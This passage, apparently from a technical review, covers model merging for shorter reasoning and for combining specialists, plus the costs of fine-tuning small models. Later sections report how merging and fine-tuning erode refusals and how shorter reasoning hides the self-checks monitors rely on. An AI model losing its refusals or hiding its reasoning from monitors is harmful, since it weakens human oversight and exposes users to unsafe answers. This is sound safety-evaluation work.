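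| Fraction | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: length | 7B pair: accuracy | 7B pair: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (short-answering model) | 78.4 | 37.5% | 34.6 | – |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 36% | 52.0 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 53% | 57.6 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 73% | 66.2 | 69% |
| 1 (reasoning model) | 88.2 | 100% | 67.3 | 100% |

With Qwen3-4B, a fraction of 0.7 shortened the answers by 27% and slightly raised accuracy, but 0.5 left accuracy three points below the thinking model's. In the 7B pair, all three merges lost accuracy, and the one at 0.5 lost nearly ten points.

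The merged models' behaviour also changed unevenly. At 0.3, the Qwen3 merge never wrote out its reasoning first, and at 0.7 it almost always did. At 0.5 it did so on 83% of GSM8K questions but only 50% of AIME24 problems, although a developer would want more reasoning on the harder AIME24 problems. The 7B merge at 0.5 wrote 86% as many tokens on AIME24 as the reasoning model but solved 20% of the problems, compared with the reasoning model's 43%.

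One fraction tends to cost accuracy because some layers tolerate the change better than others. Yu and colleagues score each layer by multiplying its curvature, which measures how sharply error grows as the weights move, by the squared distance between the two parents. Leaving out a share 1 − λ of the reasoning model's change then costs roughly (1 − λ)² times the score. Suppose one layer scores 0.1 and another 2. A fraction of 0.6 in both costs

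0.4² × 0.1 + 0.4² × 2 = 0.336

whereas fractions of 0.4 and 0.8, which have the same average, cost

0.6² × 0.1 + 0.2² × 2 = 0.116

If answer length depends mainly on the average fraction, the second merge produces answers just as short as the first and does about a third of the damage. Xia (2026) adds in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* that a merged model's output doesn't change in proportion to the fraction, so a developer can't predict a good setting from the two parent models alone.

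Still, *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a carefully chosen single fraction beat more sophisticated merging methods. A fair test of a layer-wise method should therefore compare it with the best single fraction, not just the plain average.

### How QA-Merging chooses layers and adapts to questions

QA-Merging starts with 128 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME24. The reasoning model and the short-answering model each answer every question 12 times. The method labels a question "long" if the reasoning model is right more often and "short" if the short-answering model is. If they tie, the question gets the label of the model whose answers are shorter.

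It then measures how much the parents' internal values differ at each layer, using one minus their cosine similarity. In the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the difference averaged 0.046 in the eight most different layers and 0.035 in the others, a fairly mild contrast. Most of the eight are in the middle and later parts of the network.

Within these eight layers, the method learns separate fractions for each weight. Training moves the merged model's internal values towards those of the preferred parent on each question and away from the other parent's. The method takes a plain average of the remaining layers, then adds a correction matrix that brings their outputs closer to the parents', with the reasoning model counting for 70%. These matrices add a little computation to every token unless a developer can fold them into the existing weights.

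The finished model has fixed weights, so it adapts to a question only because it has learned to reason at length about some kinds of question and briefly about others. Yang, Si and colleagues instead compute a new fraction for every question. In one version, both parents generate a quick answer, and the fraction rises when their confidence is low or differs. On Qwen3-4B this gave 90.7% accuracy with 60% of the thinking model's tokens, better than any single fraction in the table above. But the server has to run both parents and use different weights for different questions, which makes it harder to process requests together.

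Here are QA-Merging's results, with the reasoning model's figure first in each cell:

| Test | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 978 → 722 | 79.0 → 85.2 | 1,521 → 1,086 | 95.2 → 95.7 |
| MATH-500 | 3,741 → 1,761 | 80.6 → 76.3 | 6,125 → 3,191 | 96.0 → 96.4 |
| Minerva Math | 4,948 → 1,861 | 30.7 → 36.0 | 5,501 → 4,051 | 60.3 → 60.3 |
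| OlympiadBench | 7,389 → 2,895 | 30.4 → 41.2 | 14,405 → 7,225 | 72.9 → 72.0 |
| AIME24 | 17,465 → 4,018 | 29.2 → 26.7 | 20,469 → 8,394 | 83.1 → 75.6 |
| AIME25 | 13,118 → 3,259 | 25.6 → 20.0 | 23,912 → 10,157 | 80.3 → 67.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 9,492 → 2,314 | 34.5 → 28.8 | 9,032 → 7,612 | 67.7 → 66.7 |
| Average | 8,162 → 2,404 | 44.3 → 44.9 | 11,566 → 5,959 | 79.3 → 76.4 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the merged model gained 0.6 points on average, with large gains on three tests and losses on the other four. The merged Qwen3 model wrote 48.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points, nearly all of them on the two AIME sets. In both pairs, answers to AIME problems shrank far more than answers to GSM8K problems, although the method is meant to preserve long reasoning where a question needs it.

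AIME24 has only 30 problems, so any that Zhong and colleagues used for calibration were also in the test. This overlap doesn't explain the result for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because its average accuracy also rose slightly on the four tests that supplied no calibration questions. The benefit of choosing layers is less certain. Without layer selection, the average on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME24 fell from 62.7 to 58.7, but most of the drop came from AIME24, where ten points amount to three problems.

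### The low-rank hierarchical method

Yu and colleagues propose a simpler layer-wise method. It estimates each layer's curvature from random tokens, so it needs no calibration questions, and takes under 40 seconds on one chip for a 7-billion model. It then rescales the layer scores to run from 0 to 1 and sets

λₗ = target + 0.15 × (2Sₗ − 1 − average of S)

where Sₗ is the rescaled score. With a target of 0.5 and an average score of 0.4, the fractions run from 0.29 in the least sensitive layer to 0.59 in the most sensitive. Their average is 0.41, below the target, so some of the shortening may come from keeping less of the reasoning model overall.

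At its balanced setting, the method shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter pair's answers by 59.7%, from 5,276 tokens to 2,126, and raised accuracy on six maths tests from 47.3% to 48.8%. On three tests, it shortened the 7-billion-parameter pair's answers by 62% and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.9%.

Yu and colleagues also claim a 93.1% reduction in answer length, which would leave about 364 tokens per answer, a third of the short-answering parent's average of 1,088. Accuracy at this setting approached that parent's 29.8%, so a developer might as well use the short-answering model.

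### The 2025 finding of 55%

*Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared many merging methods on the same pair of 7-billion-parameter models that Yang, Si and colleagues later used. TIES drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones. AIM and Sens-Merging use calibration data to estimate which weights matter. The table's last column gives the share of answers that contain a self-checking phrase such as "wait" or "double-check".

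| Version | Average accuracy | Shortening | Answers with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 54.5 | – | 99.1% |
| Plain average | 48.6 | 34.6% | 84.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 53.5 | 48.7% | 75.6% |
| TIES | 54.8 | 53.0% | 30.5% |
| TIES with AIM | 55.0 | 55.3% | 42.6% |
| Sens-Merging | 56.4 | 49.8% | 73.4% |
| Trained to prefer short answers | 56.7 | 15.0% | 99.3% |

The 55.3% figure is the average of the percentages saved on each test. QA-Merging's 70.5% would be about 61% if calculated the same way, so the gap between the two results is about 6 percentage points rather than 15.

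The comparison also favours the merged models because Wu, Yao and colleagues stopped the reasoning model at about 10,000 tokens, and it solved 23.3% of AIME24 problems. When Yang, Si and colleagues let the same model write an average of 17,887 tokens, it solved 43.3%. In their tests, merging by task arithmetic still halved the output length but lowered overall accuracy by 2.8 points.

Merging saved much less with larger models. At 14 billion weights, task arithmetic shortened answers by only 5%, and plain averaging made them 15% longer. Lowering the task-arithmetic coefficient to 0.3 shortened answers by 58.6% but lowered the AIME24 score by 30 points. At 32 billion weights, TIES shortened answers by 28% and lowered the AIME24 score by 17 points. Wu, Yao and colleagues suspect that these parent models differed too much in mathematical ability, since the larger short-answering models were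 general-purpose ones. If so, a better-matched large pair might do better. So far, the biggest savings have come from smaller models, which are already cheap to run.

### Prompting and training for short answers

Zhong and colleagues compared QA-Merging with Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for terse notes instead of full reasoning, and with several kinds of training. These are their results for the 1.5-billion pair:

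| Method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 44.3 | 8,162 | – |
| Chain of Draft prompt | 41.0 | 2,961 | none |
| Training, Ada-R1 | 40.0 | 2,703 | 8 hours |
| Training, Query-Opt | 43.7 | 2,587 | 20 hours |
| Plain average | 42.5 | 2,559 | – |
| QA-Merging | 44.9 | 2,404 | 20.7 minutes |

The prompt was less accurate than QA-Merging and produced longer answers, including on Qwen3-4B, where it reached 71.4% accuracy with 6,358 tokens. But it costs nothing to try and needs no second model. Training came closer to QA-Merging. On Qwen3-4B, Ada-R1 reached 75.5% accuracy with 6,738 tokens, but Zhong and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the other methods at that size. The 20.7 minutes may not include the time taken to generate the 3,072 sample answers that QA-Merging needs for its labels.

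In this comparison, 12 of the 13 shortening methods averaged between 3,448 and 4,097 tokens on AIME24, whether they used prompts, training or merging. A limit of about 4,096 tokens would produce such similar lengths, although two averages on AIME25 are above it. If these runs had a limit and the original model did not, some of the 70.5% saving came from cutting answers off.

Even the simplest merge gives inconsistent results. A plain average of the same two 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 84.5% on GSM8K in tests by Zhong and colleagues, 76.8% in tests by Yu and colleagues, and 26.6% in tests by Wu, Yao and colleagues. Different prompts or software could explain the differences. Developers should measure accuracy and response length on real requests before relying on any published figure.

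### Refusals and readable reasoning

None of these four studies tested refusals or honesty, so the safety effect of merging to shorten answers is unmeasured. Zhong and colleagues tested mathematics and science, and the other three tested only mathematics. The most common pairs would be poor tests of safety because their Qwen2.5-Math parent is a base model with no refusal training to lose. Both Qwen3-4B parents are aligned, so it would be more informative to merge them at several fractions and test each merge on harmful and harmless prompts.

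Merging could make a model more or less safe. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which merges reasoning models with instruction-following ones, warns of "capability or safety drift", including jailbreak risks. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, cite work suggesting that excessive reasoning makes models easier to attack. If that is right, shorter answers might help.

The closest measurement comes from merges meant to add reasoning to a safe model, not to shorten answers. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an instruct model they had fine-tuned for safety. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the safe parent gave harmful answers 8% of the time and the reasoning parent 46%. The rate was 31% for a plain average of the two and 40% for task arithmetic, so both merges lost much of the safe parent's protection. TIES had a rate of only 2%,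 but its output was incoherent and so wasn't counted as harmful, and it solved fewer than 1% of GSM8K problems. The paper's own method, which takes different weights from each parent, kept the rate at 8% and solved 86% of GSM8K problems.

The only evidence on whether the reasoning stays readable is a count of self-checking phrases. Merging with TIES kept the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy but cut the share of answers with such phrases from 99% to 31%, so a person or program monitoring the reasoning would see far fewer visible checks. However, the phrases don't guarantee real checking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, the model made by plain averaging used them in 774 of 1,319 GSM8K answers but got only 27% of the problems right. Wu, Yao and colleagues call these "false reflections". They did not test whether the shorter text still shows how the model reached its answer.

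## Merging specialist models into one

Merging three models for code, medicine and law into one reduces the memory needed to host them from 78 gigabytes to 26, if each has 13 billion weights. As Song and Zheng point out, each request also takes no more computation than it would with a single specialist, whereas an ensemble runs every model and combines the predictions. The merged model can handle a request that needs two skills, and the developer no longer needs a program to choose the right specialist.

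Training one model on all three subjects together produces a model that costs the same to run as a merged one, but the developer needs all the training data and has to decide how to mix it. Merging saves much less memory if the specialists are LoRA corrections, because these are small and share one original model.

### TIES: trim, choose a sign, average

A plain average weakens each specialist's changes. If fine-tuning changed a particular weight only in the code model, averaging three models leaves about a third of that change. If it changed a weight in opposite directions in different models, the changes partly cancel. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that addresses both problems.

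TIES first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes and setting the rest to zero. In tests on eleven tasks, specialists that kept only the largest 20% of their changes did about as well as before. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the sum. It averages only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, then multiplies the average by a scaling factor and adds it to the weight in the starting model.

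Here is an example with four weights in which each specialist keeps its two largest changes:

| | 1st weight | 2nd weight | 3rd weight | 4th weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Medicine | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Law | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

For the third weight, the sum is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.3, so TIES averages the two negative changes and discards the code model's 0.5, which is one of that model's two important changes. TIES works well if the model can do without that change.

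Yadav and colleagues merged seven specialists made from T5-large, a Google text model. The separate specialists averaged 88.8 on their own tasks, and a jointly trained model scored 88.1. Plain averaging of the specialists' weights scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3 and TIES 76.9, still 11 points below joint training. The loss grows with the number of models merged, and with only two tasks, TIES and task arithmetic lost almost nothing.

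Much of the remaining loss seems to come from choosing the wrong signs. In a separate experiment on eleven tasks, TIES scored 66.4. With signs copied from a jointly trained model, it scored 72.0, close to that model's own 73.1. Copying the signs doesn't let a developer avoid joint training, since it requires the jointly trained model.

### DARE: drop changes at random and rescale the rest

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which drops each weight change made by fine-tuning with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. If fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.001 and p is 0.9, the change becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.01 otherwise, so the average is still 0.001.

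Each output of a layer adds up thousands of such contributions, so the random errors partly cancel. If n inputs contribute equally to the change in an output, the typical error relative to that change is

√(p / ((1 − p) × n))

With 4,096 inputs, the error is 4.7% at p = 0.9 and 15.5% at p = 0.99. Doubling the inputs to 8,192 reduces the error at p = 0.99 to 11%. Real contributions are unequal and can have opposite signs, which makes the relative error larger, but the formula may explain why bigger models tolerate more dropping. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a 70-billion-weight maths model still worked after losing 99% of its changes, while versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed.

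DARE also needs the changes to be small, typically within 0.002. A code model trained on 500 billion extra tokens differed much more from the original Llama 2. After DARE dropped just 10% of those differences, the model's HumanEval score fell from 63.4 to zero.

If the averaging argument is right, DARE alone should also do little to reduce interference, because the sum of the task vectors stays the same on average and DARE only adds noise. The table shows Yu and colleagues' results from merging three 13-billion-weight specialists made from Llama 2, which fit this prediction fairly well. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows general instructions.

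| Version | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction specialist | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| Maths specialist | – | 64.2 | – |
| Code specialist | – | – | 23.8 |
| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| All three, task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| All three, TIES with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

With task arithmetic, DARE improved programming scores and slightly lowered arithmetic scores. It had a larger effect with TIES, probably because TIES then trims mostly zeros instead of small but useful changes. When the researchers merged only the instruction and maths models, adding DARE to TIES raised the GSM8K score from 15.8 to 36.2, but task arithmetic without DARE reached 66.3.

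All four merges of the three models handled instructions and arithmetic together, which no single specialist did. But all four were worse at programming than the instruction specialist. The code specialist was itself weak at programming, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. This also undermines one of their headline results, a 19.6% gain over the code specialist on MBPP, another programming test. The merged model scored 33.0 and the code specialist 27.6, but the instruction specialist scored 34.0.

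More recent comparisons don't consistently favour the complicated methods. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that TIES and DARE caused severe losses in areas such as tool use, while a plain average of carefully chosen models was more stable. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merges of assorted public models often beat both the starting model and the best parent in general ability. Merged models tended to lose abilities when the method moved their weights far from the starting model. A developer should therefore try a plain average first and compare the result with the best single parent.

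### When merging passes on unsafe behaviour

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that merging can pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills, so one unsafe specialist can make the merged model unsafe even if the other parents are aligned. In the *ReasonAny* tests, averaging a safe model with a less safe reasoning model also removed much of the safe model's protection.

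Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to include safety data when choosing the merge weights. Suppose a developer tries scaling factors of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for a maths specialist. The merged models solve 60%, 64% and 65% of test problems and refuse 95%, 85% and 50% of harmful requests, respectively. A developer who considers only maths would pick 1.0, but averaging the two scores favours 0.6, where the model solves five percentage points fewer problems and refuses 45 points more harmful requests. The method can work only if some setting preserves both the specialist's skill and the refusals, and if the safety data resemble the requests the model will receive.

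Merging can also transfer alignment. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, found that combining a specialist model's task vector with one from alignment training made the specialist safer while keeping it useful.

Merging aligned models may do little visible harm to their safety. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of chat models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks. The merged models gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests from AdvBench.

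The choice of parent models probably explains much of the difference from Hammoud and colleagues' result. Zhe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned chat models on general instructions, code and arithmetic. The starting model could already refuse, so refusals didn't depend on any of the task vectors, although adding those vectors could still have weakened refusals. When the starting model is a base model, the ability to refuse comes only from the aligned parent's task vector, and merging can shrink that vector or trim parts of it.

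The prompts were also easy to refuse. In Chhabra and Khalili's tests, Llama 3 8B still refused nearly all plain AdvBench requests after losing half its weights. A merge could weaken refusals even if the model still refuses direct requests, just as running fewer experts in Qwen1.5-MoE reduced safety only under a jailbreak. Separating the two explanations would require testing merges of aligned parents on disguised requests, and merges with an unsafe parent on the same direct requests.

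### Which parent's behaviour survives

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used harder prompts. The researchers made two specialists from the aligned version of Google's Gemma 3 1B. One graded medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other refused disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The grading model trained on about 9,000 examples and the refusing model on about 262,000. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the refusing model trained on only 9,000. All figures in the table are percentages.

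| Version | Jailbreaks refused, large refusal set | Harm graded correctly, large set | Jailbreaks refused, small refusal set | Harm graded correctly, small set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 |
| Grading model | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 |
| Refusing model | 88.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | 81.1 | 12.7 | 58.8 | 10.5 |
| TIES | 82.2 | 0.6 | 69.2 | 0.4 |
| TIES with DARE | 85.3 | 0.8 | 29.2 | 20.0 |

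When one parent was trained on the large refusal set, every merged model still refused, even though the other parent almost never did. With the small set, merged models refused much less often than the refusing parent, and merging with DARE left the refusal rate about where it had been before refusal training.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the first result mainly to the size of the task vectors. In every block, the refusing model's changes were four to five times as large as the grading model's. The two vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they didn't oppose each other overall. But where individual changes had opposite signs, TIES resolved 73.5% of the conflicts in favour of the refusing model. If size matters in the same way for harmful behaviour, a specialist with long unsafe training would be more dangerous in a merge than one with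 brief unsafe training.

The size of the refusal set doesn't fully explain the poor grading, because grading remained poor even with the small set. The scores are below the roughly 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that the merged models often refused or answered instead of giving a grade. They may still recognise harm but no longer report it in the required form.

The refusing model's caution on harmless prompts also carried over to the merged models. The starting model answered 92.9% of these prompts and the refusing model 73.8%. With the large refusal set, the merged models answered between 72.9% and 81.0%. These results come from one pair of very small models, always merged with equal weights. The grading model is also a poor stand-in for an unsafe parent model, since it responded to harmful prompts with a grade instead of help.

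### Between a base model and its aligned version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged aligned models with their own base models to make their confidence more reliable. A service that sends doubtful answers to a larger model depends on this. To measure it, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

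calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%, and is right half the time in both groups, the error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

The next table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. An aligned share of 0.9 means the merge is 90% aligned model and 10% base model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. ToxiGen tests for toxicity, and higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer.

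| Aligned share | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (aligned model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Compared with the aligned model, an even merge halved the calibration error and scored four points higher on MMLU-Pro, but it scored 30 points lower on instruction following. At a merge weight of 0.9, instruction following was almost intact, but the toxicity safety score dropped by 28 points. Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity safety score fell similarly, from 82.8 for the aligned model to 58.1 at 0.9, close to the base model's 60.3. Its hazardous-knowledge score stayed between 58.4 and 62.5 throughout.

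The sudden drop may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. The other abilities changed gradually, but in both models the ToxiGen score fell by about 25 points or more over the last tenth of the range. Qwen's WMDP score also jumped over the same interval, from 58.4 to 62.1, and then moved by less than two points across all nine merges. A different prompt format for the aligned models could cause such sudden changes. Testing a merge at 0.95 with the same prompts would help show whether it did.

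It is also unclear whether the ToxiGen score reflects how toxic the model's own writing is. Hu and colleagues describe it as a measure of generated toxicity, but in the standard version in their testing software, the model judges whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to the even merge, as it would if the model gave the same answer to every question.

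Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public, but their scores don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges did worse than the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small and could be noise, but the claim doesn't follow from the method either, because a merge could combine the base model's tendency to continue harmful text with the aligned model's ability to follow instructions. At 0.9, the Gemma merge passed 76% of the instruction tests, compared with 19% for the base model, so its harmful answers might be more useful to someone with bad intentions. Hu and colleagues did not test refusals, so we don't know whether this happened.

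The argument makes more sense for people who download models, since anyone with both sets of weights can merge them with very little compute. But a company replacing an aligned chatbot with a merge needs to know whether the merge is as safe as the chatbot, because being no less safe than a base model would not be enough.

### Mixing data or merging models

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared merging with joint training as ways to make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers. For merging, they trained five specialists on different groups of data and combined them in 13 ways. For joint training, they tried three ways of choosing and mixing the data.

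The published gain is the average of the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Harmlessness is the average of scores on two tests, Salad-Bench for safety and OR-Bench for avoiding over-refusal. Higher is better for all scores.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
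| Best data mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| DARE | 59.6 | 57.0 | 91.9 | 38.8 | 6.2% |
| Best merge, RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

RESM, Yang and colleagues' own method, breaks each task vector into its main directions, keeps a different number of them in each layer, and gives more weight to models with unusually large changes. It also did best on Mistral, gaining 3.4% compared with 1.5% for the best data mixture. But on each model, only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture, and only two did so on both models.

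Most of RESM's lead on Llama comes from answering more harmless prompts. Its safety score fell slightly below the original's, while the best mixture's rose. If Salad-Bench alone counted as harmlessness, the gains would be

RESM: (1.4 + 8.8 − 1.4) / 3 = 2.9%

Best mixture: (2.7 + 3.9 + 1.0) / 3 = 2.5%

so the lead would shrink from 4.8 points to 0.4. Less over-refusal is a real benefit, since the original Llama did badly on that test. But a developer who cares most about refusing harmful requests would prefer the data mixture.

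These results look much better for merging than those of Yadav and colleagues, whose merged models scored 11 points below jointly trained ones. The parent models here were already capable and aligned, and they learned related preferences, while the T5 specialists learned separate tasks. Joint training was also harder with the preference data, because training for either honesty or harmlessness reduced the other.

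Merging saves little training when the developer has to make every specialist first, as Yang and colleagues did, because five runs on five groups of data process about as many examples as one run on all the data. Merging saves far more when the specialists already exist. It also lets a developer adjust the balance between them in minutes, while joint training needs another run for every new mixture.

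## Fine-tuning a small model for one job

A developer who has no specialized models to merge can still save money by training a small model to do a high-volume task in place of a large hosted one. In two hospital studies, small tuned models matched GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024, and cost far less to run. Neither group of researchers tested whether the tuned models still refuse harmful requests, and others have found that training on even harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse them.

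### How many requests pay for the tuning

If C is the one-time cost of tuning, h the hosted model's price per request and s the small model's running cost per request, the developer breaks even after

N = C / (h − s)

requests. Rasromani, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction*, give all three figures. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B to pull details about pancreatic cysts, such as size and growth, out of radiology reports. GPT-4o labelled about 6,000 reports for training and wrote out its reasoning for each. The researchers then tested the models on 285 reports that people had labelled. In the table, F1 is a score that counts both missed and false labels, with 1 as the best possible value.

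| Version | Details correct | Risk category, F1 | One-time cost | Cost per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 80% | 0.79 | – | – |
| Llama, tuned, answer only | 97% | 0.95 | $354 | $0.025 |
| Llama, tuned, with reasoning | 97% | 0.93 | $354 | $0.125 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 95% | 0.94 | – | $1 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 97% | 0.97 | – | $4 |

With reasoning on both sides, the tuning pays for itself after

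354 / (0.04 − 0.00125) ≈ 9,100 reports

which is the figure the paper gives. But this compares Llama with the most expensive way of using GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o costs a quarter as much and still gets 95% of the details right. Against that version, the tuned Llama without reasoning needs about 36,300 reports to break even.

The $354 covers chip time, other computing and storage, but not GPT-4o's labels. Buying 6,000 labels at four cents each adds $240 and raises the first figure from 9,100 to about 15,300.

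The running cost may also be an underestimate. It seems to cover a single answer per report, while the accuracy figures come from a slower method that tracks five candidate answers at once. Multiplying the running cost by five would raise the break-even point only from 9,100 reports to about 10,500. For very large jobs, however, Rasromani and colleagues suggest generating 40 answers per report and taking a vote. If every answer cost as much as the first, 100 reports would cost $5, more than with GPT-4o, and the tuning would never pay for itself.

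A year later the same kind of project was much cheaper. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B to classify how recent a brain haemorrhage is from head-scan reports. On 100 test reports the tuned model had an F1 of 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.667 for the untuned Gemma. GPT-4o's labels for 2,000 training reports cost $4.88 and the final training run cost $1.17. The tuned model then cost $0.00016 per report, compared with $0.0024 for GPT-4o, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 2,700 reports. That rises to about 32,000 reports if the cost of all 20 trial runs is included, and to about 68,000 if the hospital could also have used OpenAI's half-price service for non-urgent work.

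These figures assume the card is heavily used. Mansuri and colleagues spread the price of an $8,000 card over 4,000 hours of use a year, at 4,500 reports an hour, or 18 million reports a year. A hospital that bought the card for this task alone would need to process more than three million reports to recover the price, so at lower volumes, renting a card or sharing one with other work makes more sense.

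Labels become the main cost when people have to write them. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a small local model called Laya needed about 4,000 labelled examples to come within two points of a hosted model called Jev. If a label costs ten cents and a hosted decision a tenth of a cent, those labels cost $400, and the small model has to replace 400,000 hosted decisions to recover that cost alone.

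In the haemorrhage study, tuning on artificial reports didn't help, but tuning on real reports labelled by GPT-4o did. Mansuri and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,000 artificial reports for about $33. Gemma tuned on these had an F1 of 0.645, slightly below the untuned model.

For a job that only involves labelling text, a developer may not need a model that writes it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) describes a 700-megabyte classifier for reports of political violence that cost $5 to $15 to tune and beat all three hosted models in the comparison. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o since the hospital studies began, so a developer should redo the cost comparison with the cheapest hosted model that does the job.

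### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights only to reduce error on the training data. If a weight serves both the new job and an old skill, training will change it whenever that helps with the new job, even if the old skill gets worse, because the data has no examples of that skill to counteract the change.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss and the loss of refusals in the same models. They fine-tuned aligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered unsafely and their MMLU scores, where guessing gives 25.

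| Version | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 68.6 | 7.3% | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0 | 63.6% | 69.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0 | 57.9% | 50.6 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2 | 4.5% | 74.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3 | 9.1% | 71.7 |

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. After 5,000 examples, its score was close to guessing. LoRA prevented most of this loss, perhaps partly because the model also learned less from the data. It did not preserve Llama's refusals in the longer training run, where unsafe answers rose sevenfold while the MMLU score fell by only three points.

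A second round of tuning can also make a model worse at what it learned in the first. Llama tuned on science questions answered 90.9% of them correctly, but only 77.4% after further tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. A model that only labels radiology reports can forget a lot and still do its job, but a developer who retrains it for a second job should retest it on the first.

### Harmless data and refusals

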